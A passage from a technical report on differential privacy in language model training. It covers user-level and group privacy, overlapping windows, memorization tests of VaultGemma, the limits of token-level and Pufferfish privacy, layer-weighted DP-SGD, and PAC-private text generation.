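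The number of units explains much of this. In the formula for the noise-batch ratio, the dataset size is now the number of protected units. The Enron set has 240,173 emails but only about 18,200 senders, so where that formula holds, protecting senders takes about 13 times as much noise per unit as protecting emails. Averaging several emails per sender gives a steadier gradient, which recovers some of the loss. BookSum has only about 180 books, which probably explains why perplexity on it barely changed between an epsilon of 0.5 and 8.

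Under group privacy, keeping more emails per sender gives the model more varied data but requires more noise. With an epsilon of 1, five emails per sender worked better than two or ten, and with an epsilon of 8, ten worked best. User-wise DP-SGD needs no extra noise for extra emails because it clips only the average of each sender's gradients. It worked best when Chua and colleagues joined each sender's emails and trained on random stretches of the combined text, ignoring the boundaries between emails.

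In the same year, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, by Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, compared batches of randomly drawn examples with batches of randomly drawn users. Drawing examples worked better in some settings, but drawing users worked better when each user had a diverse collection of text.

### Text that belongs to several people

Protecting everything a person wrote doesn't protect what others wrote about them. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice hopes that Bob's recovery from surgery is going well. If the privacy unit is the sender, the email counts as Alice's, and Bob's guarantee doesn't cover it.

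Under one definition, each message is attached to its sender and all its recipients, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the contents of the messages attached to one person. Each person's guarantee then covers every email they sent or received, even if all those emails contain the same secret. It doesn't hide who wrote to whom, because neighbouring datasets have the same senders and recipients. A stronger definition would hide that too, but the known algorithms for it are too slow even for modest models.

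User-wise averaging no longer works, because one message now belongs to several users. Instead, the trainer selects a subset of messages in which no user appears more than $k$ times, then runs DP-SGD with enough noise to hide $k$ messages. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard, but a simple method comes close. It starts with the messages that involve the fewest users and adds each one unless any of its users has already reached the limit.

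Ganesh and colleagues tested this on 1.7 million research paper abstracts, treating each paper's authors as its users. With a limit of two papers per author, the simple method kept 370,019 abstracts and the best possible selection kept 374,663. Both are only about 22% of the data.

The selection also favours papers with few authors. A model trained on a random subset of the same size with the same noise was clearly better, although random selection breaks the guarantee. The difference was about as large as the effect of cutting epsilon by a factor of 1.4. Protecting everyone connected to a text therefore lowers model quality in two ways, through extra noise and a smaller, less representative dataset.

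### Overlapping windows

Overlapping training examples create another mismatch, because one piece of private data can appear in many of them, as is routine in forecasting. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict the next 7 days of patient numbers from the previous 28. Each example is a 35-day window, and if windows can start on any day, a single day appears in up to 35 of them. An epsilon of 1 per window could then mean an epsilon of 35 for that day.

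*Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work applied standard DP-SGD accounting to time series while ignoring their structure, which underestimates the privacy leak. Assuming that every window contains the private day overestimates it.

They include the random choice of window in the calculation. For example, each hospital might have a year of daily data and contribute one randomly placed window when it joins a batch. The window contains a given day about 10% of the time. If each hospital also has a 10% chance of joining the batch, that day affects only about 1% of training steps. When it does, the sum can change by up to $2C$, as with any swap.

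The trainer can fill a batch with many windows from a few hospitals or one window from each of many. Schuchardt and colleagues show that taking one from each leaks less over a long training run. Under the resulting guarantees, a recurrent network still forecast road traffic better than repeating the previous season's values, which gave an error of 0.251. The network's error was 0.124 without privacy, 0.142 at an epsilon of 2 per event and 0.157 at an epsilon of 0.5.

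A guarantee for one event is still narrower than a guarantee for a person. Protecting any 14 consecutive days hides a single hospital stay of up to two weeks, but hiding several short visits spread over the year requires a broader privacy unit.

The same problem arises in language model training whenever the trainer cuts overlapping or random stretches from long documents. VaultGemma's sequences don't overlap within one copy of a document, but a document that Google sampled twice can produce two sets of sequences with different boundaries. Each sentence in that document then appears in at least two privacy units.

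### Two memorization tests of VaultGemma

Google gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million samples, spread evenly over its training corpora, and checked whether the model produced the next 50. It counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the tokens differed. VaultGemma produced neither, while every non-private Gemma model in the comparison showed detectable memorization, so the test can find memorization when it is present. Zero matches in a million samples implies a true rate below about 3 in a million for text drawn this way.

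Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) argued in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google had mostly tested text that language models rarely memorize anyway. Most passages in a huge corpus appear only once, and Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that ordinary models very rarely reproduce such passages. They also found that the rate of reproduction rises faster than the number of copies.

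Diwan and colleagues instead used passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. They started with 15,000 passages of 100 tokens from an existing benchmark. Each passage appears at least five times in the Pile, its first half has only one continuation there, and its second half isn't simply a repeated pattern. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained. The table shows the percentage of passages for which each model completed the second half.

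| Model | Exact match | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 | 21.2 |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 passages exactly, 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, the share of passages reproduced rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. When the test required 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3%.

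These numbers measure the effect of privacy only roughly. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but is twice as large, and larger models memorize more. VaultGemma is also a generally weaker model, so it would complete fewer predictable passages even if privacy had no effect on memorization.

More seriously, VaultGemma's training corpus isn't public, so Diwan and colleagues couldn't check which passages were in it or how often each appeared. They also had no comparable set of unseen passages, like the one that exposed false positives in Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test.

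Some of the matches are clearly memorized, though. *Extracting Memorized Data from a Differentially Private Language Model* (Diwan and Alabi, 2025), a blog post about the same work, shows VaultGemma completing a hash, a long string of random-looking characters, in the code that web pages use to load the jQuery software library. No model could guess such a string, but it is public boilerplate that a great many websites copy exactly.

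### Why both results fit the guarantee

A model trained without a particular unguessable 50-token string would almost never produce it. If the string appears in one training sequence, VaultGemma's guarantee limits the probability of reproducing it to roughly delta, or $1.1\times10^{-10}$. In a million such samples, the expected number of reproductions is at most about 0.0001. Google's result is therefore what the guarantee implies for text that appears once, and it is mainly useful as a check that the training code works. It's a little surprising that a million samples turned up no widely copied boilerplate, and the report doesn't explain this.

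In the group privacy table, the chance of reproducing an unguessable string is at most about 2 in a million if the string appears in five sequences, and at most 7% if it appears in ten. Any unguessable passage that VaultGemma reproduced therefore almost certainly appeared in ten or more training sequences, and the rest of the matches were probably predictable to some degree. Text can easily reach ten sequences, for example if five websites carry it and each is sampled twice, or if five copies each cross a sequence boundary.

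Google's announcement states the same limit. VaultGemma responds almost as if it had never been trained on a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally supply information that many sequences contain. A person's phone number in a single email resembles the text in Google's test, while one in the signature of 500 emails resembles the jQuery code.

Diwan and colleagues also searched for personal data directly. They sent 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is" to VaultGemma and looked up the completions online. Two completions matched real people's public information. One gave the full name of a London council employee, with the correct employer and a working email address.

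This doesn't show memorization, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. They couldn't check whether the details were in the training data, and a model can combine a common name with an organization's usual address format by chance. For the phone number in that completion, they confirmed only the country code. The 1% rate also means little. The prompts combined six templates with ten names, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so the 200 queries could produce at most 60 different completions.

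### Shaping the noise doesn't change the unit

Non-uniform noise leaves the same gap, because every method in the earlier sections sets its noise by the largest effect of a single unit. Matched clipping limits each sequence's Mahalanobis length to 1. If seven copies of a sequence are in the same batch, they can move the sum by 7. If they are in seven different batches, their squared lengths add, and the combined effect is $\sqrt7$, or about 2.6. Uniform noise with the same per-sequence guarantee gives the same figures.

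Copies of a record can leak more when noise is linked across steps than when it is independent. In the four-step example with half the noise cancelled, adding a copy of a step 1 record at step 2 raises the squared length of the traces from 1.33 to 3.95, nearly tripling it. With independent noise, the copy would only double it. DP-BandMF's minimum gap between a record's appearances doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't apply to copies in other records.

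A larger privacy unit removes this problem but reduces the potential benefit of correlated noise. Any of a person's texts now counts as a reappearance, so the trainer has to keep all of them apart during training. When Ganesh and colleagues protected every author of a paper, they could not combine correlated noise with the privacy gain from random batches without discarding many papers, so they compared DP-BandMF without that gain against DP-SGD with it. On the research abstracts, DP-SGD did better at every epsilon from 4 to 64. Correlated noise outperformed it in some synthetic tests, mainly when epsilon was large or each user had many examples.

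User-level training offers one new way to reduce the noise. Gradients averaged over each user's texts might be similar across users, and Asi and Liu (2024) designed a method that checks this privately. If most users' gradients lie within a distance $\tau$ of each other, the method removes the outliers and adds noise in proportion to $\tau$ instead of $C$. Otherwise it stops training. Chua and colleagues calculated that the method would need less noise than user-wise DP-SGD only if $\tau$ were below about a tenth of $C$. In the Enron emails and the book summaries, $\tau$ was about as large as $C$.

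## Can privacy be counted token by token?

A trainer can guarantee privacy for each token, but for an ordinary language model, doing so requires as much noise as guaranteeing it for the whole sequence. Replacing one token changes the model's prediction of that token and every later one, so the only safe limit on a token's influence is the limit for the whole sequence. Separately, words in a text are correlated, so an attacker can often guess a hidden word from its neighbours.

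### One changed name

A next-token model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, and its training loss is a sum with one term per token. As an example, we replace Anna with Maria in the five-token sentence "Yesterday Anna saw a doctor". The table gives invented gradients for a two-parameter model and a clipping norm of 1.

| Term | Predicts | From | Gradient with Anna | Gradient with Maria |
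|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yesterday | nothing | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | the name | Yesterday | (2, 1) | (1, −0.5) |
| 3 | saw | the first two tokens | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 4 | a | the first three tokens | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 5 | doctor | the first four tokens | (0, 1) | (0, −0.5) |
| Sum | | | (3, 4) | (2, −1.5) |
| After clipping | | | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Term 2 changes because the name is its target, and terms 3 to 5 change because the name is in their context. Term 1 doesn't depend on the name, but clipping changes its contribution too. Clipping divides the first sum by 5 and the second by 2.5, so term 1 contributes (0.1, 0) to the first clipped sum and (0.2, 0) to the second.

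In a sequence of $n$ tokens, replacing the token at position $i$ changes $n - i + 1$ terms. For the second token of a 1,024-token sequence, that is 1,023 terms.

The gradient of term 2 is therefore only part of the name's contribution. Yu, Singh and colleagues, who designed ATDP, treat it as the whole when they split a record's gradient into sensitive and non-sensitive parts, so terms 3 to 5 would fall in the non-sensitive part. The sensitivity limit doesn't depend on this split, because ATDP clips the gradient of the whole record.

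### Why one token needs as much noise as a sequence

Let $g(x)$ be the clipped gradient of a sequence $x$, and let $x'$ be the same sequence with one token replaced. Both gradients have length at most $C$, so

$$\lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert \le \lVert g(x)\rVert + \lVert g(x')\rVert \le 2C .$$

In the example, the change has length 1.41. It would reach 2 if the two gradients pointed in opposite directions, which the structure of a general network does not rule out. Replacing the entire sequence has the same limit of $2C$, so it needs the same noise.

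Blanking out a single token can move the gradient sum further than removing the whole sequence can. Removing the sequence takes away one vector of length at most $C$, while blanking a token replaces that vector with another of length at most $C$, which can move the sum by up to $2C$.

Clipping each term separately doesn't help on its own. If each term in the five-token sentence is clipped to $C/5$, the name can change four terms by up to $2C/5$ each, or $1.6C$ in total. But the first token can change all five terms, for a total of $2C$ again, and the guarantee has to cover a secret in any position.

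### Structures that would limit the influence

Truncated attention would lower the limit on a token's influence. If each prediction uses only the previous $k$ tokens, a token affects at most $k + 1$ terms. With each term limited to $C/n$, the token's influence is at most $2C(k+1)/n$. For $n = 1{,}024$ and $k = 31$, that is $C/16$, which is 1/32 of $2C$.

The model would see only about two dozen words of context. Because each attention layer passes information further along, the limit has to hold for the whole network, so each layer of a 12-layer model could look back only two tokens. Clipping the terms separately can also weaken the signal. If the terms' gradients all point the same way, their sum can still reach length $C$, but if they point in unrelated directions, it reaches only about $C/32$. The reduction in noise relative to signal is therefore anywhere from 32-fold to none.

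The closest published analysis is by Schuchardt and colleagues, who study forecasting windows and allow for the full $2C$ whether the private value is context or part of the forecast. In their analysis, if one person can change a value by at most $v$, adding noise of standard deviation $v$ to the whole window has the same effect as sampling the private value only 38% as often. Words have no natural $v$, because swapping Anna for Maria isn't a small change in a number. Schuchardt and colleagues leave token-level language modelling to future work.

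The trainer could also hide the name from later predictions. If terms 3 to 5 can't use it, only term 2 depends on it, and clipping each term separately limits the name's influence to $2C/n$. Hiding every token would leave the model nothing to predict from, so the trainer would again need a detector to choose which tokens to hide. The model would also learn less about how names relate to the rest of a text.

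In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, removing terms like term 2 from the loss but leaving the name in the context. A public reference model scores short windows of text by how unlikely they are, and training skips predicting the most surprising windows. The team tested this by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, on 11,250 coding chats that contained 100 invented private values, each repeated in 100 chats. Given roughly the first three quarters of each value and 128 attempts to complete it, an attacker approximately recovered 66.3% of the values after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3% with the strongest masking. Masking the same number of random tokens left the rate between 66% and 80%.

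So most word-for-word memorization probably comes from the terms that have the secret as their target. But this is an empirical result, not a guarantee, and terms 3 to 5 still depend on the name. The model could learn that "Yesterday Anna saw a" continues with "doctor", and an attack that only tries to complete the secret wouldn't detect this.

A language model looks up each input token as a row of numbers in a table. If the trainer updates a separate input table, the row for "Anna" has a nonzero gradient only when the name is in the batch. Freezing the table removes that signal and does little harm in fine-tuning, but every other layer still processes the name's numbers. A useful limit on one token's effect would need a cap on how much the gradient can change when the row changes, and such caps multiply across layers. If each of 12 layers could double a difference, the total factor would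 be 4,096, and the limit of $2C$ that clipping already gives would almost certainly be tighter.

The trainer could instead add noise to the embeddings, as in *DP-Forward* (2023). Anything the network computes from the noisy embeddings is then post-processing, so the privacy loss doesn't depend on how many later terms use them. In a next-token model, the name is also the target of term 2, so the trainer would have to add noise there too. Adding noise to embeddings is a form of local privacy, so it takes much more noise than private training. *DP-Forward* reports that earlier token-level methods used epsilons as large as 175, under a looser definition.

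### How existing proofs handle the dependence

Selective-DPSGD handles the dependence on earlier tokens by adding noise to the recurrent network's hidden state. Shi, Cui and colleagues treat as private both the loss term that predicts a marked token and the term after it. Terms 4 and 5 then depend on the name only through the noisy state, so they are post-processing.

A transformer has no such bottleneck, because its attention layers directly use the representation at the name's position when predicting "doctor". A trainer would have to add noise, in every layer, to everything that attention can pass from that position to later ones.

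The proof for Selective-DPSGD also assumes that swapping a secret changes the clipped gradient by at most $C$, but the change can be as large as $2C$. Correcting this raises the epsilon of a single noisy update on WikiText-2 from about 9 to about 22 at $\delta = 8\times10^{-5}$, not counting any privacy gained from sampling batches at random.

Shi, Shea and colleagues avoid the dependence in JFT by running ordinary DP-SGD on whole sequences in the second stage. That works for any network, but the noise is the same whether a sequence contains one secret token or a thousand. *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) also counts privacy by whole sequences. It trains a detector to recognize contexts that could lead a model to reveal a secret, and defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one flagged sequence.

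Local methods, which add noise to the text itself, can count privacy per token, but the total grows quickly. *STAMP* (2026) uses metric differential privacy, in which the allowed difference between two words grows with the distance between them. It sorts tokens into groups with different budgets and adds noise to each token independently. For two sequences $w$ and $w'$, the probability of any result can differ by a factor of

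$$e^{\sum_i \varepsilon_i\, d(w_i, w'_i)},$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the budget for token $i$ and $d$ is the distance between the two words. For 20 tokens with a budget of 1 and a distance of 1 each, the factor is about 500 million. The theorem also compares only sequences with the same pattern of groups, so it doesn't hide the pattern.

A language model can exploit this large total budget. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes models restoring texts that a privacy method has altered word by word. With a loose budget, enough correct words remain for the model to infer the ones around them. With a strict budget, it more often relies on wrong words that the noise introduced. Reconstruction is post-processing, so it doesn't break the guarantee. The guarantee for the whole text was already weak, even though the budget for each word looked small.

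These proofs all compare two versions of the data with the same unmarked text, so the inequality holds however much the unmarked text reveals about the marked text. But the inequality limits only what the model adds to an attacker's knowledge, so it can't protect a secret that the unmarked text already gives away, such as the masked diagnosis in a record about chemotherapy.

### Pufferfish privacy

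Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Pufferfish*, offered a definition that takes correlation into account. The trainer specifies pairs of secrets, such as "Anna has flu" and "Anna has a cold", and a set of priors. Each prior is a probability distribution over whole datasets, and it describes what an attacker might believe, including how records or words depend on each other. An algorithm $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every prior $\theta$, every pair of secrets $(s_1, s_2)$ that are both possible under $\theta$, and every output $\omega$,

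$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(\text{Data}) = \omega \mid s_1, \theta] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(\text{Data}) = \omega \mid s_2, \theta].$$

This limits how far the output can move the attacker's odds. If the attacker thinks the odds of flu against a cold are 1 to 4, at $\varepsilon = 1$ the output can raise them to at most about 2.7 to 4. Ordinary differential privacy compares two fixed datasets, so its probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. Pufferfish probabilities also include the attacker's uncertainty about the data.

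That uncertainty can run out. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, constructed algorithms that reveal nothing about the secret in one run and everything after a few. Suppose Anna's record has four equally likely values, two in which she is ill (A1 and A2) and two in which she is well (B1 and B2). The algorithm publishes a pair of records:

- If she is ill, her true record goes on the left and a random "well" record on the right.
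- If she is well, a random "ill" record goes on the left and her true record on the right.

Every pair, such as (A1, B2), is equally likely in both cases, so the odds don't change after one run and the Pufferfish epsilon is zero. But if a second run gives (A1, B1), the right side has changed and the left side hasn't, so A1 must be the true record. Identifying the true record this way takes three runs on average.

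Adding more secrets to the definition doesn't prevent the collapse. Bai and colleagues give another algorithm, for a dataset of random bits, that reveals nothing about any single bit in one run but reveals the whole dataset after three runs on average. Training takes thousands of steps, so a Pufferfish guarantee for one step implies little about the trained model.

Earlier researchers found the same weakness in simpler settings. *Composition Properties of Inferential Privacy for Time-Series Data* (2017), by Song and Chaudhuri, proves that two algorithms, each with Pufferfish epsilon $\varepsilon$, can have a combined epsilon above $2\varepsilon$ even when the data form a simple chain. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016), by Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, introduces the Markov Quilt Mechanism, whose epsilons add up if every run uses the same division of the data into near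 and distant parts.

### When Pufferfish guarantees add up

Bai and colleagues proved what it takes for Pufferfish epsilons to add up in general. Let $D$ be a dataset in which $s_1$ is true, and let $D_1, D_2, \dots$ be those in which $s_2$ is true. There must be weights $\beta_\ell$, adding to 1, such that for every output

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) = \omega] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\prod_\ell \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_\ell) = \omega]^{\beta_\ell}.$$

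After many runs, the outputs fit one dataset best and the attacker's uncertainty no longer protects the data, so the algorithm's own randomness has to. If all the weight falls on a single dataset, the resulting condition is the inequality of differential privacy. A set of these conditions, without redundant ones, provably survives post-processing only if every condition has that form. A Pufferfish algorithm that keeps its guarantee over many runs and after post-processing therefore has to satisfy a kind of differential privacy.

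They also show how to convert in the other direction. Suppose an algorithm satisfies differential privacy for each single entry of the data with parameter $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}$. Choose the $b$ entries most closely tied to the secret, including the secret itself, and let $a(b)$ be the most that all the other entries together could reveal about it, as a change in the log-odds. The algorithm then satisfies Pufferfish privacy with

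$$\varepsilon_{\text{puffer}} = b\,\varepsilon_{\text{DP}} + a(b)$$

for any choice of $b$. The first part is group privacy for the nearby entries. The second covers distant ones, and the trainer has to count it only once, however many times the algorithm runs.

Their simplest example is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each value depends directly only on the one before it. Each entry is a secret 0 or 1. If an entry equals the previous one 90% of the time, their formula gives the following values. The last column uses $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}} = 0.0315$.

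| Nearby entries, $b$ | Leak through the rest, $a(b)$ | Total epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 4.43 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 2.42 |
| 11 | 1.07 | 1.42 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 41 | 0.04 | 1.33 |

The best choice is 23 entries, and a Pufferfish epsilon of 1 then requires a per-entry epsilon about 32 times smaller. If the correlation is weaker and an entry repeats only 60% of the time, three entries are enough and the factor is 3.6.

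Bai and colleagues tested the conversion on location check-ins, which they modelled as a chain with 78 types of place. The task was to name the three most visited types in each country. At a Pufferfish epsilon of 1, their method identified the top type 88.5% of the time, compared with 46.4% for the Markov Quilt Mechanism. They attribute the gain to being able to choose a differentially private algorithm suited to ranking. When they allowed for errors of up to 20% in the prior's probabilities, accuracy fell to 81.8%.

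### How far this is from a transformer

The text used to train a transformer is very different from these chains. An entry's influence in a chain fades with distance, so $a(b)$ soon becomes small as $b$ grows, but a name on the first page of a document can reappear on the ninth. If even one mention lies outside the group of $b$ entries, it can reveal the secret completely, in which case $a(b)$ is infinite.

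The prior is also much harder to specify. A chain with 78 states has 6,084 transition probabilities. One over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have 2.5 billion and would still capture only the dependence between adjacent tokens. If the prior is wrong, the true epsilon can exceed the stated one by as much as the error in $a(b)$, and nobody knows the true $a(b)$ for natural text.

The theorems also cover only guarantees with $\delta = 0$, which DP-SGD can't give. Bai and colleagues expect similar results for $\delta > 0$ but haven't proved them. Mahloujifar and colleagues considered a related definition, inferential privacy, for their work on protected attributes, but they knew of no training algorithm that satisfied it and also used the public part of a record.

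Sequence-level DP-SGD handles correlation within a sequence by hiding all 1,024 tokens together for a single epsilon, so an attacker gains nothing extra from the words around a secret unless they also appear in other sequences. A token-level guarantee with less noise would give up some of this protection. If the truncated model with 31 tokens of context were trained on text as strongly correlated as the 90% chain, hiding 23 neighbouring tokens together would involve 54 loss terms instead of 32, and the part of epsilon left for them would be 0.72 instead of 1. By a rough calculation, the best-case reduction in noise would fall from 32-fold to about 14-fold.

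## Can noise be set by measured leakage?

Measured leakage can guide where a trainer puts the noise, but it can't show how much noise is enough, because other attacks might succeed where the tested one failed. One recent method weights a network's layers by how much they reveal in a test on public data, but its privacy proof has a gap. Another approach, PAC privacy, measures how much a system's outputs vary between possible training sets. It supports a real guarantee, but a narrower one than differential privacy. PAC privacy can hide whether a model trained on a record while still allowing the record's text to be released.

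### Weighting layers by attack risk

Some services give customers a network's internal representations instead of its final answers. In *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations via Layer-wise MIA-risk-aware DP-SGD*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that membership inference on image classifiers works better on deeper layers. Their method, LM-DP-SGD, gives those layers more protection.

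1. Train a shadow model, which has the same architecture as the real one, on public data. For each layer, train an attack that guesses from the layer's representations whether an example was in the shadow model's training set, and record its error rate.
2. At each step of private training, divide the length of each record's gradient in each layer by the record's total clipped length. Average these ratios over the batch to get one weight per layer.
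3. Multiply each weight by the layer's error rate raised to a power between 2 and 5, then rescale the weights so that their squares add up to 1.
4. In each layer, keep the direction of the record's gradient but set its length to the layer's weight times the record's clipped length.
5. Add up the records and add uniform noise, as in DP-SGD.

The noise is the same size in every layer, but a vulnerable layer gets a weaker signal, which has much the same effect as adding more noise to it. If the attack is wrong 40% of the time on a shallow layer and 27% of the time on a deep one, raising these error rates to the power of 3 gives the deep layer about a third of the shallow layer's weight.

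The table gives attack accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50. The most exposed layer is the one with the highest attack accuracy.

| Images | Epsilon | Most exposed layer, no privacy | Most exposed layer, DP-SGD | Most exposed layer, LM-DP-SGD | First layer, DP-SGD | First layer, LM-DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 5 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
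| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 66.1 | 64.7 | 61.8 | 49.7 | 52.5 |
| CelebA (faces) | 8 | 72.4 | 68.5 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 60.6 |

LM-DP-SGD lowered the peak by 1.7 to 2.9 points but made the first layer easier to attack. Its test accuracy stayed within about two points of the best baseline. The risk estimates are rough because Meng and colleagues measured each attack's error rate on the same examples they had trained it on, so an attack that overfits makes its layer look riskier than it is. They didn't test language models.

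The proof has the same kind of flaw as ANADP's. Meng and colleagues show that each record's contribution has length at most $C$ and conclude that the sensitivity is $C$. But the weights in step 2 come from the current batch's raw gradients, so adding a record also changes every other record's contribution.

Suppose a network has two equally risky layers, and each of the 100 records in a batch has a gradient of length $C$ split evenly between them. The weights are (0.71, 0.71). Adding a record whose gradient has length $100C$ and lies entirely in the first layer changes the weights to (0.92, 0.38) and moves each of the other 100 contributions by $0.39C$. If those contributions point the same way, their sum moves by $39C$, but the noise was chosen to hide a change of $C$. Even if no gradient is longer than $C$, this shift in the sum can be about as large as $C$.

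The measured risks come from public data, so they don't break the privacy guarantee. If the trainer also took the gradient ratios from public data, or from earlier noisy gradients, each record would affect only its own contribution and the DP-SGD guarantee would hold. But that guarantee would be no stronger than ordinary DP-SGD's. At an epsilon of 8, the definition of differential privacy allows an attacker to be right 99.97% of the time, so the proof doesn't guarantee the gains in the table.

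### PAC privacy

PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy limits how much better an attacker's guesses can become after seeing the output. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) applies it to classifiers that answer queries while their weights stay hidden. The curator, who runs the system, draws the training set from a pool of records by a rule, such as including each record with probability one half. The attacker knows the pool, the rule and the training procedure, but not which set the curator drew.

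The curator limits the mutual information between the training set and the outputs. This is the average amount that an ideal attacker learns about the training set, measured here in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose an attack would succeed with probability $p_0$ without the outputs and $p$ with them. A limit of $B$ nats then guarantees that

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \le B.$$

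For membership inference, $p_0$ is one half. A budget of 1/4 nat caps the attacker's success at 83.8%, and one of 1/1,024 nat caps it at 52.2%. The same $B$ also gives a cap for any other attack on the training set whose $p_0$ is known.

To choose the noise, the curator runs the procedure on many possible training sets and measures how the outputs vary. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th independent direction, Gaussian noise with variance

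$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}}{2B}$$

in that direction keeps the leakage below $B$. GeoClip's noise has the same shape, but GeoClip uses the variance of gradients between records, and PAC privacy uses the variance of whole outputs between training sets. The curator doesn't need to clip anything or calculate a worst-case sensitivity. The measurements cover all the possible training sets and don't single out the real one, so the size of the noise gives nothing away.

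Repeated queries complicate this because the real training set stays the same, so each answer narrows down which set it could be. Noise that would confuse a new attacker may not confuse one who has seen a thousand answers. Zhu and colleagues have the curator work out, after each answer, what an ideal attacker would now believe, and use that to set the noise for the next answer. They prove that $T$ answers with a leakage budget of $b$ each leak at most $bT$ in total. To make the calculation feasible, they allow only 128 possible training sets, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and train a model on each set in advance.

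### Generating text from 128 models

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) extended this method to language models. Their pool held 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 canaries. They fine-tuned 128 versions of GPT-2 small with LoRA and picked one at random as the real model.

1. The public GPT-2 lists its 200 most likely next tokens.
2. Each of the 128 models picks one token from the list. The models use the same random numbers, so those with similar predictions usually pick the same token.
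3. If all the picks agree, the system releases that token without noise.
4. Otherwise, the system measures the disagreement, weighting each model by the ideal attacker's current belief that it is the real one. It adds matching noise to the real model's pick and releases whichever of the picked tokens scores highest.
5. It updates the attacker's supposed beliefs.

The attacker can choose the prompts and knows the whole pool and all 128 models. The only secret is which model is real, and the attacker sees only the released tokens.

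The table shows how often each system predicted the next token of unseen Wikipedia text correctly, in percent.

| System | Most likely token | Sampled token |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.2 | 25.6 |
| PAC-private, $2^{-32}$ nats per token | 42.4 | 30.6 |
| Real model alone, without noise | 42.8 | 30.7 |
| Fine-tuned on all 2,048 articles | 43.9 | 31.5 |

The private system kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning when it chose the most likely token and 84% when it sampled. Most of the shortfall came from training on half the articles, and the noise had no measurable effect. Accuracy barely changed when the budget fell from 1/16 nat to $2^{-32}$ nat, although the noise grew more than 10,000-fold.

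The system can tolerate this because the 128 models agree on about 83% of tokens, which need no noise. When they disagree, the noise at the strictest budget is typically 21,000 times as large as the real model's vote, so the system picks almost at random from the tokens the models chose, of which there are usually two. This reduces accuracy only slightly because no model had picked the right token at 70% of these positions.

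It also explains why the leakage is so small. Whether the models agree or not, the released token hardly depends on which one is real. But it does depend on the other 127 models, which together trained on every record in the pool.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their PAC privacy method with PMixED, a differentially private system that averages the predictions of several fine-tuned models after moving each prediction towards a public model's. They set both to cap the success rate of membership inference at 73.1%, the limit that an epsilon of 1 implies. PMixED kept at most 56% of its own models' gain over the public model when the budget covered 100 tokens, and at most 3% when it covered a million. The PAC method kept 98% in both cases. The comparison favours PAC privacy because the two guarantees match only on membership inference. The test also used a small corpus and at most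 32 PMixED models, while PMixED's published setup used 80.

### An unusual record

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also tested what happens when a model memorizes a secret. They forced the 64 models whose training sets contained a canary to output it. Without noise, the system's output revealed almost perfectly whether the real model had trained on the canary, but at a budget of $2^{-16}$ it revealed nothing measurable. The system still output the canary about half the time, whether or not the real model had trained on it.

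If the canary were Anna's phone number, an attacker would get the number about half the time but learn nothing about whether the real model's training set included it. If Anna's record had never been in the pool, no model would have memorized the number, and the attacker would almost never get it. Differential privacy compares these two cases. For it to allow that difference, $\delta$ would have to be about one half, which is no meaningful protection.

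This was a forced test. In normal fine-tuning, none of the models picked a canary even when it appeared 64 times in the data. The list of 200 public tokens also blocks strings to which the public GPT-2 assigns very low probability. A larger model that memorizes more would have less of this accidental protection.

The attacker in this setup already knows the pool, so the guarantee hides only which half of it trained the real model. To hide who its patients are, a hospital would need a pool that combines their records with similar records of people who aren't its patients.

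Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low even if severe leaks occasionally occur. A procedure that in 1.4% of runs reveals whether it trained on Anna's record, and otherwise reveals nothing, leaks only 0.01 nats. Under differential privacy, the same procedure would need a $\delta$ of at least 0.014, over a thousand times the $10^{-5}$ that many experiments use.

### Many queries and released weights

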